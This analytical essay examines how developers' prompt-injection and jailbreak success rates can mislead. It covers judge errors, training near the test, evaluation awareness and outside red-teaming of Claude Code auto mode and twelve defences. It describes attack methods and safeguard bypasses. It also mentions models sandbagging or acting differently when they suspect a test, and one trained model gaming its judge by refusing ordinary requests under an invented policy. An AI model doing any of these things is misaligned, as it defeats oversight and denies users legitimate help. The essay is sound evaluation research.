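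The other tests in the card don't settle whether practice on older models made Opus 5 look more resistant to attacks in the coding test than it is. In the computer-use test, the reduction was also 92%. The attacker there learned directly on the test cases, but Anthropic doesn't say which models it learned on. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a success within fifteen attempts fell by only 64%. Gray Swan and its partners chose those attacks because they worked on many models. Apparently neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was a target when participants wrote them, since Anthropic flags only Gemini 3.1 Pro as a target. If practice on older models did help Opus 5 in the coding test, one would expect a smaller reduction on attacks collected from other models. But the scenarios and the way of counting also differ, so the smaller reduction is weak evidence at most.

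The 1,000-attack example shows why Anthropic was right to warn that Gemini's score is not directly comparable with the others. Opus 4.8's coding rate would need the same warning if Shade practised on that model.

### What fairer attacks cost

One remedy is to retune the attacks for each model. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, attackers can do this within each conversation by probing the model, reading its answers and changing strategy. OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all *n* attempts, for increasing values of *n*.

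Tuning attacks afresh for each model takes a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that the jailbreaking method GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) for each harmful request at its usual settings. A method in which one model writes attacks on another needs fewer, but still about 60,000. A developer that compares five models has to repeat this work for each one.

The two models also no longer face identical attacks, so a difference between them could come from the attackers. Human red-teamers who start with the old model may be more skilled, or more bored, by the time they reach the new one. Giving both rounds the same hours or computing budget helps, but one round may still find stronger attacks by chance. Attacks also have to be tuned to every model in the comparison. CAISI wrote its new attacks for the upgraded Sonnet alone. Comparing the resulting 81%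 with the previous Sonnet's rate on older attacks would be the same mistake in the other direction, and would make a real improvement look like a sharp decline.

The other remedy is to collect attacks on a third model and run them against both the old and new models. Every model is then tested on the same list, which the developer can reuse, but the comparison is less precise. In the example, about 10 of the 100 attacks succeed against each model, but chance could easily make that 13 for the old model and 7 for the new one, which would look like a 46% reduction. The developer needs a much longer list to rule that out.

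When two models are compared using attacks collected from a third, the choice of the third model matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which discusses the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Attacks collected from a weak model may therefore fail against both of the models being compared. Attacks from a robust model are more likely to transfer, but collecting them takes many more attempts. At Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5% in the competition, 100 successes would take about 20,000 attempts.

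The third model must also be about equally related to the other two. An earlier model from the same company probably shares more weaknesses with its immediate successor than with the one after that, so using it would bring back some of the bias the developer was trying to remove.

### Training close to the test

A developer can also train a model to resist one family of attacks and then test it with the same family. If it does, the attack success rate will fall by more than the model's vulnerability to attacks in general.

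OpenAI's main prompt injection test is open to this objection. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. It reports that robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a 94% reduction. Much of the improvement may be real, since training against an automated attacker is a sensible way to make a model more robust. But the test doesn't measure how Astra would do against an attacker whose methods differ from GPT-Red's.

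For jailbreaks, OpenAI took more care to test unfamiliar attacks. Half the prompts in each static set come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. Comparing the two halves is useful because their average can hide a large difference. A refusal rate of 91.5%, for instance, could mean that a model refuses 91.5% of prompts from each attacker, or 99% from the familiar one and 84% from the other. In the second case, unfamiliar attacks would succeed sixteen times as often.

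OpenAI also kept the attackers in its multi-turn test out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. This is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the GPT-Red result is, although the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises and may reflect its staff's ideas about what an attack looks like.

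In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in a test. Its score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not. A better score on a test close to the training material can therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. The study looked at a model's own misbehaviour rather than its resistance to attackers, so it doesn't prove that training against prompt injection fails in the same way.

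Developers have good reason to train their models on the attacks they find, since it would be unreasonable to leave a known weakness unfixed just to keep a test valid. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that Astra resists them, much as software companies retest old bugs. A high score on those attacks shows that the fixes have held, which is useful to customers, but it is weak evidence of how well Astra would resist attacks that nobody has found yet.

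The alternative is to hold some material back. Anthropic did this with its browser environments but does not say it did so with the 40 coding scenarios. Dziemian explains that Gray Swan withheld some of the competition's attacks from the companies for use in future tests. Even then, a model can learn the general style of the attacks from those its developer received.

### When the model recognises the test

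A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, an assistant might notice that an inbox contains only a few emails, all unusually convenient for the task, and treat a suspicious instruction more carefully than it would in a real office.

Suppose attacks on each of two models succeed 10% of the time in ordinary use, but never when the model recognises a test. If the old model recognises 10% of test scenarios and the new one recognises half, the developer will measure success rates of 9% and 5%. That is a 44% reduction, even though the two models are equally easy to attack in practice. Recognition could also raise the measured rate, if a model treats a harmful action as harmless because the environment is obviously fake.

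Evidence that models recognise tests is now fairly strong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo, an outside evaluator. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities, then checked whether it deliberately underperformed. The model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, and in none from the comparison condition. It still answered almost everything correctly, so in this case it did not act on its suspicion.

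Apollo was more worried about GPT-6 Astra. In a statement quoted by Transformer, it concluded that, given the higher rates of evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment or misalignment.

The trend continued with the next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment. That conclusion follows if evaluation awareness makes models behave better in tests. This seems plausible, but these results don't establish it.

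None of this evidence measures how much awareness lowers an attack success rate. Most of it concerns what models do of their own accord, and a model that hides its own misbehaviour from testers isn't necessarily better at spotting an instruction planted by an attacker. OpenAI also observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in the GPT-6.2 models, so greater awareness evidently didn't guarantee a better score against attackers. OpenAI responded to the regressions by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

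In Anthropic's alignment tests, Opus 5 was less likely than Opus 4.8 to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic doesn't know why. If the same was true in the prompt injection tests, awareness of being tested would have helped the older model more and made the reduction look too small rather than too large. But a model can suspect a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity, it found cases in which the model was aware of a grader that it never mentioned.

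### Are the tests harder than real life?

Developers answer the charge that their attackers are too weak by arguing that test attackers have advantages real ones don't. Anthropic makes this argument about its adaptive tests, in which the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI accepts that a weak attack can make safeguards look better than they are, but points out that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. It wants tests to match the adversary the developer is worried about.

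This is a good reason not to read 7.03% or 31.5% as the chance of a successful attack in ordinary use, but it is less convincing about how much attackers need to know. The attacks that CAISI and its British partners wrote for the simulated workspace also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. CAISI took this as a sign that real attackers might succeed without detailed knowledge of their target.

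Anthropic's coding attacker also had one disadvantage compared with a real attacker. It learned on earlier models, whereas a criminal who wants to attack users of Opus 5 can pay for access to Opus 5 and practise on it for as long as Anthropic doesn't notice.

Giving the attacker 200 attempts doesn't make the relative reduction reliable either, because practice on the old model helps the attacker more against that model than against its successor.

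## How does the choice of scorer shape the figure?

An attack success rate also depends on the judge. Human judgment is the usual standard because people can assess whether an answer would help a criminal, but people are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had two people label 80 responses that all contained harmful material. The two labelers disagreed on five, and in two of these, a polite refusal at the start had misled one of them.

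People who score responses also need a definition of success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A team that counted only usable instructions would find fewer successes in the same responses.

A keyword rule searches the response for set phrases. It might count every response as compliance unless it contains words like "I can't help with that". Such rules take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same text, but they misclassify refusals in unfamiliar words as compliance and responses that apologise before complying as refusals.

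Model judges can take meaning into account. Some are classifiers trained to recognise harmful responses, and others are general chat models given grading instructions. Their mistakes are harder to predict than those of a keyword rule.

A programmatic checker ignores the wording of the answer and looks only for the effect of the attack.

### How judging errors change a reduction

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Let α be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

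TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose a developer cuts the true rate from 10% to 1%, and its judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03 for both models. The measured rates are

old model: 0.9 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 11.7%

new model: 0.9 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.9%.

The developer reports a 67% reduction when the true reduction is 90%, because false positives make up about three quarters of the new model's apparent successes and less than a quarter of the old model's.

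The developer can fix this with little effort by having people read every response that the judge flagged. Removing the false positives leaves rates of 9% and 0.9%, which is again a 90% reduction. The developer has to do this for both models, because if it checks only the new one, the rate appears to fall from 11.7% to 0.9%, or by 92%. Reading only the flagged responses also doesn't find the successes that the judge missed.

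Missed successes, like weak attacks, do not change the relative reduction if they lower both rates by the same proportion. But suppose the judge has no false positives and catches 90% of successes against the old model but only 50% against the new one, perhaps because the new model surrounds its harmful answers with warnings. If the true rate falls from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 9% to 2.5%, and the developer reports a 72% reduction when the true reduction is 50%.

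Scoring error can raise or lower a developer's reported failure rate. To know which, a reader needs to know how often the judge misses successful attacks and how often it counts failed ones as successes, for each model separately. Overall accuracy isn't enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly counts 16% on the second.

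A scorer can make more errors on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often misclassified a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that error with other models.

### The same responses under different judges

Gao compared four automated judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. Three annotators had already labelled each response, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. The rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports for each judge.

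| Judge | Real successes caught | Failures wrongly counted | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | under 1% | 3% |

The same responses give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. But the three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions or test any leading commercial model. A large developer's judge would probably do much better. The HarmBench classifier may also do better here than elsewhere, because its makers built this set to validate it.

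Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) used more recent judges in *When Scanners Lie*, a study of Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often each succeeds. Most of Garak's built-in judges are keyword or pattern rules. The team ran 25 categories of attack on three models and scored each of the roughly 23,000 responses with both Garak's own judge and Grok-4.1. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, including six in which they disagreed on more than half.

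Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference for deciding which judge was right. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. The rules did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing every rule with a model would have made some results worse. Part of Grok's advantage could come from Grok and GPT-5.2 making the same mistakes. One team member labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which makes the reference reasonable but not independent of the team.

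Two model judges can disagree just as badly. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular ones on 5.27 million responses and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The models they compared all derived from the same Mistral model, so a judge may not score a developer's old and new models consistently even if they are closely related.

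The most pessimistic results come from Schwinn and colleagues, a team that includes Beyer. They ran five common attacks on four open models and compared four safety judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's comparison, was right about 45% of the time on one Llama model's responses to undisguised harmful requests and 58% on a Gemma model's.

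Schwinn and colleagues tested judges on hard cases, so these figures don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and for the accuracy figures they balanced the sample so that half of the responses were actually harmful. This left out plain refusals, which make up most of the responses in a typical test and which almost any judge gets right. Hard cases still matter when the attack success rate is low, because a handful of them can make up most of the responses counted as successful attacks.

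The scoring errors also changed which attack looked strongest. Best-of-N, which tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the most promising response, had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after correction for false positives. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

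If a developer knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people label a sample of responses, using it to estimate the error rates, and then correcting the result. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

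With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03, this turns 11.7% and 3.9% back into 10% and 1%.

The correction becomes unreliable when few attacks succeed. Suppose the developer estimated the 3% false positive rate from 200 harmless responses, six of which the judge got wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 6%. The new model's true attack success rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 3%, and the reduction could be anywhere from about 74% to 100%.

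The developer also needs human labels for both models. In the second example, the judge caught 90% of successes against the old model and 50% against the new one. If the developer assumes 90% for both, it corrects the new model's rate from 2.5% to 2.8% instead of to 5%, and the calculated reduction stays at 72%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with real models, though on exam questions rather than attacks. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two model judges, working without the answers, scored Gemma about 12 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this gap to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points,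 roughly three times its true lead.

### Do models go easy on their own answers?

A developer that needs a model judge may well choose one of its own, and that judge may favour its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that had failed a criterion when the answer was their own.

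On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers as those of unrelated models. But it judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, so this ratio compares two small error rates. The practical effect was clearer on a medical benchmark, where self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick, however, judged its own answers there more harshly than those of other models. A program can't check most of the medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference.

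Earlier studies probably exaggerated how much models prefer their own answers when acting as judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that gets a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. They repeated four earlier studies, but also replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge preferred that one. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after they accounted for this effect.

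This criticism applies less to Pombal and colleagues, who already compared each judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards unrelated models. Together, the two papers suggest that self-preference is real but usually modest, and that it varies a great deal between judges. It can even be reversed within a model family. One of Fiedler's judges, Gemma 4, underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen.

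None of this work measured attack success rates. If self-preference carries over to jailbreaks, a developer's judge would miss more harmful answers from the developer's models than from a competitor's. That would distort comparisons between companies more than comparisons between the developer's old and new models, since the judge is related to both the old and the new ones.

### Training a model on its own examiner

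Developers also use judges in training. The judge scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the developer then tests the finished model with the same judge, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to produce answers the judge scores highly.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Zhou trained models on maths problems using a judge that had no answer key. The judge passed more and more of the answers, but the share of correct answers stayed the same.

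Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale studied the effect in more detail in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used one large model as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained three other models using those judges' scores. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell. The judges had passed an ordinary check beforehand, in which the largest had an agreement of 0.88 with the large model (1 would be perfect).

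Switching to a different judge for the final test helps, but not always enough. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring, one small Llama model learned to get high scores from the large model as well. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it beat the baseline model on about 90% of creative writing tasks. It won by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented policy and praising its own refusal, even though the researchers had already instructed the judge to guard against such tricks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, answers that exploited some judges also partly fooled a judge from another model family, while answers that exploited a weaker judge hardly did.

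The same process could unintentionally make a measured attack success rate fall further than the true rate. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful answers from the old model, and the judge recognises 90 of them. The developer trains the model against that judge, which removes 80 of those 90 answers and none of the 10 that the judge missed. The true rate falls from 10% to 2%, a reduction of 80%. The measured rate falls from 9% to 1%, a reduction of 89%. The judge's TPR has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 because training removed only harmful answers that it could recognise.

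That is a hypothetical case, and the experiments above were about maths and general helpfulness. A developer can check for the problem by comparing its judge's ratings with people's. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports such a check, from a project where model judges supplied both the training signal and the final scores. Three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the stage of training or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81), but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. The team therefore relied on it to measure changes during training, but not absolute levels of harm. That is reasonable if the judge is equally lenient throughout training, but a single agreement score for all the responses can't show whether it is.

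### What a program can and can't check

A programmatic checker, such as the one in Anthropic's browser test, avoids most of these problems when a successful attack leaves a definite trace. Neither the tone of the answer nor the company that built the model affects the result. Training against such a checker is also less risky, because the surest way for a model to pass is to resist the attack.

A program can apply its scoring rule perfectly and still fail to measure safety if the rule defines unsafe behaviour badly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

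More plausible rules have gaps too. Suppose a program checks whether an assistant has sent a user's private emails to the attacker's address. It would record a failed attack if the assistant sent them to a different outsider, copied them into a public document, or tried to send them but ran into a bug in the simulated mail server. Depending on the rule, it might also record a successful attack if the assistant sent the attacker an empty message.

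Such gaps distort a comparison if the two models fail in different ways. An old model might carry out the whole attack, while a new one collects the private emails, drafts the message and then stops to ask the user for confirmation. Under a strict rule, that counts as complete resistance, although a hurried user might well click "yes". The person who writes the rule has to judge whether it should count as a partial success for the attack, and that decision applies to every later run of the test.

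A program can rarely check whether a jailbreak succeeded. It can run attack code against a test machine to see whether the code works, but it can't determine whether instructions for making a poison are accurate enough to be dangerous. Developers still have to rely on people or model judges to score answers of that kind.

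## What happened when outsiders tested the same systems?

Outside tests are the most direct check on a developer's attack success rate, because someone else writes the attacks. In August 2026, two outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding assistant that can run commands on its user's computer, produced rates of zero and up to 80%. Both tests were run with auto mode switched on.

### No successes in 720 attempts

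Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with a program that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic announced on 7 August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that most subscribers would soon get auto mode by default. It published several tests to show that the change was safe, including one it had commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs.

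Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Claude Fable 5. The only competing model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex with a comparable setting called Auto-review. Of the 720 attempts against Sol, 42 (5.83%) succeeded.

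Anthropic does not say whether it or Trajectory Labs chose the models, the settings and the rival. Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort, "max", and the Claude models ran at "high". Both assistants used a browser tool that Trajectory Labs had built, so the safeguards in each company's own browser extension were not tested. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

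The attackers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. This was a sensible choice for comparing the newer models, since the attackers had not practised on any of them. Related models tend to share weaknesses, so the attacks should have worked better against Claude than against GPT, unless Anthropic had since fixed those weaknesses. But the choice also means that nobody had adapted an attack to Opus 5, or to auto mode as Opus 5 uses it.

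With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, a less prominent result that makes the zero harder to interpret. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the results are very weak evidence about auto mode itself, though they are good evidence that these models resist attacks written for an older Claude. The test was much better for OpenAI's equivalent, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against Sol with full access and Auto-review cut that to 5.83%, a reduction of 69%.

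In Anthropic's own browser test, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 with no safeguards, about forty times the average rate in the Trajectory Labs test. The scenarios were different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that outside tests are not always harder on the model.

### Ten successes in fifteen runs

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation in a blog post. In July, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told him at a public event that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

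Two researchers soon reported attacks that did succeed. On 12 August, veganmosfet (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, reported success in 6 of 10 trials against Opus 5 in auto mode. Two weeks later, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He wanted to see how Anthropic's zero would hold up against a targeted attack. He asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and in 10 of 15 runs it ended up running an attacker's code on the computer. He tried three variants of the attack five times each, and they succeeded 3, 3 and 4 times.

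Five runs are very few. The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with so small a sample, but an exact interval can be worked out directly from the probabilities. For 4 successes in 5 runs, the lower limit is the true rate *p* at which 4 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 28%.

The upper limit is the rate at which 4 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

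1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 99.5%.

The same method gives these intervals for the other results:

| Result | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, 3 of 5 (two variants) | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Rehberger, 4 of 5 (one variant) | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| Rehberger, all runs, 10 of 15 | 67% | 38% to 88% |
| veganmosfet, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

Most headlines used the 80%, which is the best of three small samples. If all three variants worked only half the time, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would succeed in four or more of its five runs. The pooled result is a better guide, although it treats three related attacks as one. Rehberger disclosed the small sample size in his first sentence, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

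Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that the product was working as designed. The rest of the reply is public only in his paraphrase, which describes auto mode as a convenience and its classifier as a best effort that can't guarantee security. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic also said a classifier can't be expected to catch a determined attack assembled from harmless-looking steps. The Next Web presents that point as Rehberger's own interpretation, so it is unclear who made it first. Both accounts advise running coding assistants in an isolated environment with restricted network access.

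The reply is reasonable as a description of the product, since Anthropic had written in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and had recommended that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. The reply is less consistent with how Anthropic's staff had promoted the zero result. Rehberger cites a post in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen prompt injections to approximately zero.

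### How both results can be true

Chance can't explain the gap, so the two tests must have measured different things. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%, even if all ten attempts in a scenario succeed or fail together. If Rehberger's attack had worked 4% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would have been less than one in a thousand.

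In the German article *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that both figures are correct. They differ mainly because Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned to an older model, whereas Rehberger built his for Opus 5 in auto mode. The same difference raised CAISI's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. Both sets of attacks were "unseen", since Anthropic could not have trained on them, but only Rehberger's were aimed at the system under test.

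The attacks also differed in kind. In a second post, named after Rehberger's, Willison (2026) passed on a reader's observation that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. It took a series of steps that each looked sensible, and the environment turned the last one into an exploit. A test of prompt injection could therefore be accurate and still miss this danger. The distinction matters for interpreting the zero, but the user's computer still ends up running somebody else's program. In a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command.

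Finally, the two rates have different denominators. Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 scenarios, while Rehberger measured how reliably one finished attack worked. Suppose Trajectory Labs had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. The attempt-level rate would have been 7 in 730, or about 1%, and the scenario-level rate 1 in 73, or 1.4%. Anthropic could have truthfully reported either figure, even though an attacker who knew which scenario to use would have succeeded most of the time.

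Anthropic's announcement also contained results that should have made readers wary of the zero. In one study, a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command among their routine permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a strong argument for auto mode over tired humans, but auto mode still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

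Apollo Research tested Anthropic's auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them, and Apollo tested it again, this time including attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The share of attacks that auto mode's classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses. Still, the same announcement reported 0% for another set of attacks, and the higher figure came from attackers who were specifically looking for weaknesses in auto mode.

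### Twelve published defences under stronger attack

The auto mode episode involves one product and 25 runs by two researchers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares claimed and measured rates much more broadly. It covers 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

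The 12 defences work in four ways. Some add wording to the prompt so that the model pays more attention to the user's own request. Others train the model on examples of attacks, and others put a separate filter in front of the model to detect malicious text. The rest rely on a secret, such as a test phrase that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

The team itself tested two of the prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, against both fixed and adapted attacks. The fixed attacks in the public AgentDojo benchmark had a success rate as low as 1%. When an automated search adapted the attacks, the rate rose above 95%. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark, and the adaptive search reached 96%.

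These results put a ceiling on how much a defence can have helped. An unprotected model can't fail more than 100% of the time. If attacks succeed 96% of the time with the defence in place, the defence therefore reduces the rate by at most 4% against that attacker, whatever reduction it achieved against weaker attacks. The same calculation works for 11 of the 12 defences:

| Defence | Type | Success rate under adaptive attack | Largest possible reduction |
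|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | above 95% | under 5% |
| RPO | Prompting | 98% | 2% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training | 100% | none |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% | 4% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | above 90% | under 10% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% | 29% |
| MELON | Secret | 95% | 5% |

The 95% for MELON is for an attacker who has read about how it works. The search still reached 76% when the attacker lacked that knowledge. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needs a different measure because its developers also tested whether an attacker could get the model to do a different task correctly. Nasr and colleagues did this with over 80% accuracy, about what they would expect from an undefended model.

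Human attackers did better still, beating every defence they faced in an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios where the team compared the two directly, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it, which resembles the situation of a popular product but not that of a product with a single attacker who makes little effort.

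Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Their rates therefore don't predict everyday failures, and neither did the near-zero rates. They also picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they warn against using the results to rank the defences. They did check every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

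These findings may apply less directly to the rates that large developers report for their models, because most of the 12 defences came from research papers and were add-ons to existing models. Anthropic and OpenAI also now use adaptive attackers in several of their own tests, as the paper recommends. The findings most undermine results that still rest on a fixed list of attacks. A near-zero rate on such a list carried almost no information about these 12 defences, and some of those the team broke most easily had near-zero rates on public benchmarks.

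The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it was hardly a group of industry outsiders. It broke several defences, including Google's own Model Armor. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, one of the paper's main contributors, also contributed to the auto mode announcement ten months later. So Anthropic had expert knowledge of the limits of testing with attacks that aren't adapted to the defence when it published a failure rate of zero.

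### A jailbreak that worked across many requests

OpenAI disclosed in a May 2026 article on outside testing that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is a single pattern that gets a model past its safeguards on many different requests. This one got prohibited answers across a set of malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had given the institute, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. The institute's experts built their own software to apply the jailbreak consistently.

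A universal jailbreak can barely raise the average attack success rate. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 jailbreak patterns on a range of requests, and 999 of them always fail while one always works. The attack success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who has the working pattern succeeds every time, and one person can share it with thousands. If the developer's testers hadn't found that pattern, the measured rate would have been zero.

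The finding does not show that GPT-5.5 was worse than its predecessor. The institute's experts may have needed far more work to jailbreak GPT-5.5 than an older model, and recording only whether a model was jailbroken would miss that improvement. OpenAI makes a related point when it asks testers to report their budget and effort. But it also says that a test of simple prompts alone would have supported only a narrow claim about GPT-5.5's safeguards, and could have missed how likely and how severe an expert's attack would be.

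OpenAI published this about its own model, as Anthropic did with its 7% and 11% figures. Developers sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them, and outsiders would have known less about GPT-5.5's safeguards if OpenAI had kept the exercise private.

### Where outsiders and developers agree

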